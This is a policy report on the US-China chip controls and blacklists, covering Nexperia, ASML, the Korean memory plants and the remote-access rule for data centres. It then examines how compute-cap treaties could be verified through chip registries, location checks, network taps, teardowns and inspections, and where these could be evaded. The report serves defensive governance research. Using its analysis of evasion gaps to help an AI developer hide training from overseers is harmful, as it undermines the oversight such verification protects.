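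The two courts have given incompatible orders. On 2 November 2026, the Dongguan court issued a ruling that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property. On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech to use the ruling that way and ordered it to withdraw two of its Chinese claims within a week. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China.

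The officials appointed by the Dutch court are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which it would keep the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake and are not trying to expropriate it.

American ownership rules give Nexperia a strong reason to look for new investors. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching still owns the shares, so the Affiliates Rule would apparently cover Nexperia again if the rule's suspension ended on 10 January 2027, regardless of who votes those shares. Reducing Wingtech's stake below 50% would remove that risk. To Wingtech, that looks like a forced sale that a suspended American rule helped bring about.

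Both companies have lost heavily. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace its Chinese plants. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, to 2.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Some of that fall may be because Wingtech began selling its device-assembly business after BIS listed the company. The Chinese and Dutch governments agreed in July to help the companies settle (Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026)), but the litigation has since grown.

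The Nexperia case is weak evidence about AI accelerators. Nexperia makes simple chips on old production lines, and China could restrict their supply because they were packaged there, whereas TSMC packages nearly all advanced accelerators in Taiwan. AI servers contain basic power chips of the kind Nexperia sells, but server makers buy far fewer of them than carmakers do. The case is better evidence about the effects of ownership. The US blacklisting of Nexperia's parent company, and a rule that Washington enforced for only six weeks, helped split a global manufacturer in two, and it stayed divided after Washington suspended the rule.

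### ASML

ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. The Dutch government declined to renew its export licence in 2019, after American officials lobbied against the sale. Since September 2023, ASML has also needed Dutch licences to export its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology but can still make fairly advanced chips.

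In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two further ASML models because they contained American parts, however small their share of the value. The Dutch government brought those models under its own licensing in September 2024, and the United States let the Dutch rule replace its own. Restrictions stayed about as tight, but ASML now applied for licenses in The Hague instead of Washington. Allied governments often prefer this arrangement because they keep formal control and can adjust the rules to their own industry. But it may not protect ASML in China, because Article 12 covers discriminatory measures by any foreign state, and Wingtech's suit is already testing its use against Dutch measures.

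China accounted for 14% of ASML's sales in 2022 and 36% in 2024, when Chinese chipmakers were buying machines ahead of tighter rules. ASML forecast a share of about 20% for 2026. The company could survive losing its Chinese customers because chipmakers elsewhere want more machines for AI chips, but sales to China have helped pay for its research.

American lawmakers want to restrict more of this trade. A House committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in the previous year, mostly legally. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls before Washington applied its own rules to their companies. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports a push to add several export-control measures to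 the annual defence bill.

ASML also depends on Chinese materials. Its machines contain rare-earth magnets, and the company prepared for delays when China announced its October 2025 package, though it said its stocks would last for some months. A serious interruption would hurt ASML, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, as well as Chinese chipmakers, which need spare parts and maintenance for the ASML machines they already own. This mutual dependence may explain why neither The Hague nor Beijing has cut the other off completely.

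### Samsung and SK Hynix

South Korea's two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, built large factories in China before the chip controls existed. By most estimates, Samsung makes more than a third of its flash storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes about the same share of its ordinary working memory in Wuxi. Chinese customers buy roughly a fifth of what Samsung sells and a quarter of what SK Hynix sells, though these shares vary from year to year. Both companies make their HBM in South Korea, so the Chinese plants matter less for AI accelerators than these figures suggest.

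The plants depend on American tools. When the US government restricted exports of such tools in October 2022, it gave the two companies a one-year exemption. A year later, BIS made the permission indefinite by approving the plants as "validated end users", which could receive listed equipment without a licence for each shipment.

BIS withdrew this status in August 2025, effective at the end of the year. It said it would grant licenses for the plants to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade. At the end of December it approved equipment for 2026, so the companies now need permission each year. A memory plant needs new tools every year or two to make the next generation of chips. If it can only replace worn-out machines, its products gradually become too expensive to sell, and the owner loses most of its investment even if no one orders it to leave.

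Washington has also tried to get Korean companies to give up legal sales. When China was investigating Micron in 2023, the White House asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from replacing the American company's sales in China, according to the *Financial Times*. Beijing could have accused the two companies of discriminating against Chinese customers if they had openly agreed, but an open refusal would have annoyed the US government, which decided which tools their factories could buy.

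Beijing makes similar demands. In April 2025 Korean newspapers reported that MOFCOM had written to Korean manufacturers, warning them not to send American defence companies products containing Chinese rare earths. Seoul has generally negotiated exemptions with both governments in private. These exemptions have kept the factories open, but the companies could not enforce them if an official changed their mind.

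### China's measures against Japan

On 6 January 2026 MOFCOM banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, or for any use that would strengthen Japan's armed forces. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, had said two months earlier that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten the country's survival, which might justify using force under Japanese law. The ban therefore responded to a dispute over Taiwan, not to chip controls.

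The ban affected chipmaking even though MOFCOM said civilian trade could continue. For months, almost no Chinese gallium or yttrium reached Japan. Licensing officials may find it hard to separate civilian from military buyers when one Japanese conglomerate supplies both, or they may be using the uncertainty deliberately. The day after the ban, MOFCOM also threatened Japanese sales to China by opening an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films of silicon.

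Japan has leverage of its own because its companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires, and about half of all silicon wafers. Since July 2023, after talks with Washington, it has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. But Tokyo Electron, its largest equipment maker, has recently earned about two-fifths of its revenue in China. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan tightened the equipment rules further, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. A Japanese supplier can therefore lose access to Chinese materials because of a decision about chips or a remark about Taiwan, even though it has little influence over either.

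### The American rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best accelerators can rent them from a data centre in Malaysia. This was legal for years. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The rule that Washington announced in mid-November 2026 took effect on the 19th and has two main parts. The first requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the sender knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It applies whether or not the customer is on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final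 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also applies if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later gives Chinese customers enough access to cross the threshold.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

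TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832, and 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

Renting 758 H100s to Chinese companies would cross the threshold. So would renting just over 200 of the newer B300s, which each have a TPP of about 60,000 and would fill three server racks. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, concludes that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

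The rule counts data centres that share work and data over a network as one, so operators cannot avoid it simply by spreading chips across several sites. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and another 400 in Singapore. The operator needs a licence if the sites are linked, because their total is about 12.7 million, but not if they are separate, because each then provides only about 6.3 million.

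The second part requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The exemption lets Amazon or Microsoft build in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, which gives local companies reason to suspect a commercial motive. Washington could answer that it has more power to inspect and punish American operators than foreign ones.

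The rule also gives foundries such as TSMC and Samsung fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. Data centre operators in Johor and chipmakers in South Korea must therefore investigate who ultimately owns their customers.

BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. The Treasury also leads the trade talks with China, so Beijing has little reason to dismiss this rule as the work of an agency that was not following the talks.

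### How Southeast Asia reacted

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said two days after the announcement that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investors and lenders are reassessing projects that rely on Chinese tenants, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing had brought Malaysia 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026.

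Singapore said it was studying the rule and talking to American officials. A government spokesperson said it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) saw a risk to the region's reputation but also a chance to strengthen oversight. Malaysia had already begun to do so in July 2025 by requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

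Operators that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If Washington refuses to grant one and a Malaysian operator ends a Chinese tenant's lease, the tenant could try suing under Article 12, as the shipper did in Shanghai. MOFCOM has threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese companies and those of other countries (Global Times). China's blocking rules address very similar conduct, so MOFCOM would have little trouble finding a legal basis for countermeasures.

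Operators have 60 days to comment on the rule, and they can dispute some of its claims about the legality of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Changing the threshold would be the most useful concession for companies with a few Chinese customers. Companies that built whole campuses for one Chinese tenant need a licence or a new tenant.

### Why governments seldom use their defensive laws

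The European Union's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them recover damages from anyone who harms them by applying those laws. The statute covers only the laws listed in its annex, which are US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so it does not apply to US export controls on China.

The statute's record explains why few governments want to extend it. When Washington restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, the EU updated the annex to protect trade with Iran, but the French oil company Total and many others left anyway. They had more business in the United States than in Iran, and EU law could not restore their access to American banks. In a 2021 case between Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, and a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, the EU's highest court held that a company may end a contract without giving a reason. If the evidence suggests the company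 was obeying a listed American law, it must prove otherwise, but judges must also consider whether keeping the contract would cause it disproportionate losses. If the EU added chip controls to the annex, ASML could face penalties in Europe for following American rules that it has little choice but to obey.

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, targets governments instead of companies. If a foreign state restricts trade or investment to force the EU or a member state to change a policy, the EU can respond with tariffs, export controls, or limits on investment and public contracts. The European Commission first has about four months to investigate. At least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must then agree that coercion has taken place. The EU must normally try to negotiate before it retaliates.

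President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested considering the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument against China's rare-earth controls in October 2025, and called for it again in January 2026 when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. The EU did not use it either time. Member states have different things to lose: Germany's carmakers need Chinese magnets and customers, the Netherlands has ASML, and several eastern members depend on American military protection. The instrument's definition of coercion also fits this trade conflict poorly, because both the US and China could deny that they were coercing anyone. The US says its chip rules protect its own security, and China's export ban on Nexperia was a response to an earlier action by the Dutch government.

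Laws like the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument may be worth keeping even if nobody uses them. The EU designed the instrument partly as a deterrent, after China blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021. But it can deter other countries only if they believe the EU might use it, and that belief weakens each time EU governments discuss using it in a dispute and then decide not to.

Governments in third countries have achieved more by bargaining privately with the United States or China. The Netherlands sought an exemption from the Affiliates Rule for Nexperia, South Korea obtained annual licences for its chipmakers, and the EU negotiated its "green channel" for rare earths. Such deals help particular companies quickly without risking a wider trade war. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan jointly refused to apply new restrictions from either side, they could threaten to withhold lithography machines,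 memory and photoresist, which neither the United States nor China can easily replace. But the chance of an exemption gives each country a reason to settle separately and leave the others to resist.

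## What AI safety verification would need from chipmakers and data centres

Suppose the United States and China each promised to train no AI model with more than an agreed amount of computing power, to test every advanced model before releasing it, and to tell the other government promptly about serious AI accidents. Checking each promise would require a different degree of access to the other country's chips.

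Verifying the cap on training would require the most from chipmakers and data centres. A state that has trained an oversized model can leave it out of its reports, so the other side needs evidence that no such run took place anywhere. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking that declared data centres did what their owners say, that these centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large stocks of chips remain undeclared. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end chips, which excludes home computers and most small clusters.

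To check a test, inspectors need access to one model and the chips that run it. They must know that the company releases the same model they tested, and the company must know that the inspectors cannot copy the model. Some chips have a protected mode, called Confidential Computing, that runs only programs both sides have approved. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But to check a promise to test *every* advanced model, inspectors would again need to account for chips, because some models could be hidden.

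A government can report an accident without giving anyone access to hardware. Checking that it has not concealed one is much harder, and the evidence would probably come from staff or computer logs. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and that five years of serious effort might make this possible. They judged that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified either, but could be after five years of such effort.

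### Shavit's proposal of 2023

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out a design that much of the later work builds on. During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns. At random moments, software built into the chip would save a copy of these weights and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal them. The owner would also keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

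Inspectors would later pick a random sample of chips from a worldwide directory that recorded each chip's owner from the factory onwards. They would visit those chips, read the fingerprints and ask the owners for the transcript behind each one. To check a transcript, they would repeat short stretches of the training on an isolated group of computers that both sides trusted.

The number of visits depends on the share of an owner's chips, q, that took part in the forbidden run. If each chip saves f snapshots a day on average and the inspection covers T days, inspectors who check s chips find at least one snapshot from the run with probability

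P = 1 − [1 − q(1 − e^(−fT))]^s.

Shavit suggests one snapshot every ten days and an inspection period of 30 days, so about 95% of the chips in the run would hold evidence. If the run used a tenth of the owner's chips, inspectors would have to check 24 of the owner's chips to be 90% sure of detecting the run, whether the owner had ten thousand chips or a million. If the run used a hundredth, they would have to check 242.

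On these assumptions, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for training runs of roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, and Epoch AI's count, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, is 20.2 million. Shavit also left open the research problem of how to test reliably whether a transcript is genuine, which is a central part of the design.

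### Finding the chips

Inspectors would record each new accelerator at the factory, follow it through packaging and testing, and enter its serial number and owner in a registry when it reached a data centre. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and suggested filming their key machines continuously. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 methods and concluded that a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

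Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip plants. Several of the proposals would therefore need another way to check the plants' production figures.

Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI had to rely on public sources, so governments could get better data by requiring owners to declare their chips.

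Once a chip is running, a location check can show roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that this could be working in about a year, at a cost of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

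Avellar and Grunewald designed these methods mainly for American export controls. In their plan, Nvidia or AMD would run the servers and BIS could request the checks. A treaty would need servers that China also trusted. It would also need the same checks on Nvidia's chips in American data centres and on Huawei's chips.

Inspectors could also pick a chip by its serial number and ask the owner to send it in within a day or two. This would disrupt data centres very little, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips. Avellar and Grunewald proposed sending the chips to American embassies or trade offices. Shavit suggested a neutral inspection site, which would suit a treaty better.

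### If 5% of the chips are missing

Suppose factories make 1,000,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and the registry loses track of 5% of them. That leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for. At Shavit's figure of 10^15 operations a second for each chip, they could perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 operations a day.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk | 10^25 | About 2 days |
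| Shavit's projection for a model with 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | About 29 days |
| Shavit's projection for a model with 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | About 8 years |

These times assume that every chip works at full speed. Real training runs fall well short of that, so they would take perhaps two or three times as long.

Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier AI development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and the largest runs have probably grown since. The missing H100s would be too few to match the leading developers, but more than enough to exceed a cap set at thousands of chips. If the missing chips were instead Nvidia's newer B300s, which have nearly four times the rated performance, they would equal about 190,000 H100s.

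A small percentage error in a registry can leave a large number of chips untracked. Losing track of 5% of the world's 20.2 million chips would leave about a million missing, and keeping that number below 5,000 would require the registry to cover more than 99.97% of them. However, some missing chips would be broken or scattered among small owners, and only someone who controlled thousands could use them for a large training run. Other methods can also find chips the registry misses. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 50,000 H100s in one place would draw about 50 megawatts, and satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts.

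### Recording what the chips did

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the owner used them for. One approach uses secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software. That software can then issue signed records of the code, data and model the chip worked on. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the necessary security features. According to Ansari, however, current versions do not cover jobs spread across many chips, and the largest training runs use thousands.

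A more ambitious idea is to put a meter on the chip to count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meter, plus another four years to get it into enough chips. Even if chipmakers began now, that would take until sometime between 2032 and 2034.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features on current chips are robust enough for a treaty. Replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would also have to trust a chip's designer and manufacturer, which would be hard for a Chinese government that is already suspicious of American chips.

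The alternative is to attach separate monitoring devices to existing chips. A network tap records some of the data passing between chips or servers, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. A tap that recorded everything on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples or process the data as it arrived. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, develops this approach without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

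Other devices measure electricity use, which lets inspectors estimate how hard the chips worked. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the owner can account for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a large training run. Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise, so this method suits rules that can tolerate some undeclared use.

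*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one type of verification device, a secure processor sealed in a case with the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed such devices as needing research and development. Lack of money may be one reason, as Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for them in 2024.

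Harack and colleagues propose combining simple monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Companies could bring their models and records there for checking, and only the result would leave the building. They think a few years of serious work could make this possible.

### Taking chips apart

Each government would want to know that a foreign monitoring device could not spy on it before allowing the device into its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, oversee manufacturing and take apart a random sample. A laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit. Companies already do this to investigate faults and settle patent disputes. The process destroys the chip. An advanced chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory with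 several copies can work on different layers at once.

Teardowns would also help inspectors compare an accelerator's security features with the published design and confirm its speed, which they need to estimate total computing capacity. If a chip were twice as fast as its maker declared, inspectors would underestimate its capacity by half.

China's blacklisting of TechInsights would make it hard for that laboratory to take part in verification. Inspectors could use another laboratory if it could get the chips and the chipmaker disclosed enough of the design. After the US blacklisting of Sophgo, Huawei would also want limits on who saw the results.

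### Inspectors and staff

On-site inspection is the most mature method. Inspectors would review shipping records and a plan of the building, then visit to match serial numbers against the registry and check that the equipment works. They could leave cameras behind to show whether anyone moved the chips. Counting the chips would not show what they had computed. Scher and Thiergart say that such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and that more access can often make up for missing technology.

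Employees may know about violations, so Baker and colleagues propose confidential whistleblower programmes and regular staff interviews. The interviews would be limited to agreed questions to protect trade secrets. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be, and there will be fewer witnesses as AI takes over more of the work. Intelligence agencies can look for violations in another state without its cooperation, though they may be unable to share their evidence.

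### Which firms each method needs

The last column of the table describes what would happen if the listed firms were barred from dealing with one of the two governments or its companies, with no licence or exception. Its entries are inferences from what each method requires, because nobody has tried these methods under a treaty.

| Method | Maturity | Firms and states needed | If the firms could not deal with one side |
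|---|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Engineering work needed, according to Ansari | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, ASML, SMIC; their governments | Costlier: a neutral body would have to do the counting |
| Location checks | Early version built; about a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei; states that host the servers | Impossible on chips whose maker cannot supply the software |
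| Signed records and meters on chips | For meters, 18 months to 4 years of development and 4 more to spread | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei and their foundries | Impossible on that maker's chips |
| Added monitoring devices | Under 2 years for one design, according to Scher and Thiergart; still at the research stage in 2026 | Data-centre owners, makers of network equipment; Nvidia for taps between its chips | Costlier for whole servers; impossible between individual chips |
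| Jointly trusted data centre | A few years of serious work, according to Harack and colleagues | A host state; chip suppliers acceptable to both sides | Costlier: inspectors might have to adapt programs to other chips |
| Chip teardown | In commercial use | Laboratories such as TechInsights; chip designers | Costlier: another laboratory would have to do the work |
| On-site inspection | Ready now | Data-centre owners such as Microsoft and Alibaba; both governments | Costlier: neutral inspectors would have to go instead |
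| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready now, reliability unknown | AI developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek; both governments | Unaffected by a ban on trade in chips |
| National intelligence | In use | No firms | Unaffected |

The methods marked "impossible" depend on the chip's maker. Only Nvidia can readily add a location check to an Nvidia chip or redesign the links between its processors, and the same is true of Huawei and its chips. Inspectors could replace a laboratory or a supplier of power sensors much more easily, although a substitute would need time to win both governments' trust.

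A break with the chipmakers would hardly affect accident reports, which rely on staff and on messages between governments. It would make a declared model harder to test if the maker could not support the chip's protected mode, but testers could use a jointly trusted data centre instead. It would most affect a promise to cap training, because inspectors would have to account for nearly every large stock of chips, including those whose makers could no longer help them.

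## Whether blacklists make verification harder: the argument step by step

The claim that blacklists make AI safety verification harder rests on four premises:

1. Listings make each country distrust hardware that the other made.
2. Listings split the supply chain, so inspectors must deal with two sets of chipmakers instead of one.
3. Listings give companies a reason to hide the chips they own.
4. Listings cut off the engineers and researchers who would design and carry out the checks.

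Each of these would do some harm on its own, so the claim could hold without one or two of them. But much of the evidence concerns controls on goods, such as the American ban on selling the best accelerators to anyone in China. Those controls would remain even if both governments removed every name from their blacklists.

### Distrust of hardware

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, a weaker accelerator Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

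The regulator's statement, as quoted by TRT World (2025), gave two grounds for concern. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Neither shows that the H20 contained such technology. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) presents the summons as a way to protect Chinese users' data. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

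Nvidia denied that anyone could reach or control its chips remotely. It then published a longer denial in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that any built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia accepted software that monitors chips with the owner's knowledge and consent, but not a switch the owner cannot remove.

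Beijing may have had a commercial motive, because doubts about the H20 helped Huawei. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the chip. But the fear of tracking had some basis. Reuters reported the same month that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were in the packaging and the servers, not in Nvidia's chips.

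### The American bills on chip location

The lawmakers' proposal that the Chinese regulator mentioned, the Chip Security Act, has since come close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had diverted the chip.

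The bill leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of the buyer's premises, statements from companies and location signals from the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can move chips beforehand. For a similar reason, nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice.

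The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this. Three security companies wrote to Congress in support of the bill, but they develop location technology and said they would benefit, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

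On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Politico described the endorsement as significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, though they had not by 5 December.

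| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, limit remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to match American rules |

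Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Did the distrust come first?

The US and China distrusted each other's hardware years before BIS listed Huawei in 2019. In 2012, a congressional committee advised American companies to avoid Huawei and ZTE equipment. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), later showed that the agency had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance devices in it. Even if both governments dropped their lists, Chinese officials would still have good reason to open an American chip before putting it in a sensitive data centre.

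However, trade restrictions have added the fear that a government enforcing a blacklist may want a device to stop working, whereas a spy would want it to keep running. China saw this risk in May 2025, when BIS briefly cut off the country's supply of chip-design software. An accelerator that has to report to an American server would look like another product that the US government could cut off.

The purpose of a check also affects whether people accept it. Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin worried that the latest American rules were "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped customers get approved. Malaysian customers would then get chips in return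 for being tracked. The Chip Security Act offers China no such exchange, because its purpose is to keep chips out of China.

The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. The H20 dispute was about tracking to enforce a ban on goods, and Nvidia was on neither country's blacklist. But a treaty might use the same location checks, which Chinese officials first saw proposed as a way to police Chinese buyers.

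### A divided supply chain

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI accelerators in China in 2025, roughly two-fifths of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Reuters reported in 2026. Huawei supplied about half of them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, around twice as many as in 2025.

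These counts make China look closer to self-sufficiency than it is, because Huawei's accelerators are much less powerful than Nvidia's newest ones. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 is a better measure of capability. But the number of chips and makers also matters to inspectors. They could once have learned most of what they needed about China's AI chips from Nvidia and TSMC, but now they would also need information from Huawei, SMIC and several smaller Chinese companies.

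China has helped to create this division by restricting purchases of American chips:

- In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China, according to the *Financial Times*.
- In November 2025 Reuters reported that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.
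- In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told not to admit Nvidia's H200, which Washington had just agreed to sell.
- In May 2026 sales of H200s to ten Chinese companies stalled for lack of Chinese approval.

The US government was keeping Nvidia's best accelerators out of China, and the Chinese government was blocking the next best. Faisal reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

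Blacklists explain only part of this. They pushed Huawei and other listed companies towards Chinese suppliers, but China turned away the H200 after Washington had relaxed its controls. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia had an interest in that conclusion, though China's later purchasing limits are consistent with it.

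### Would each side accept checks on its own chips?

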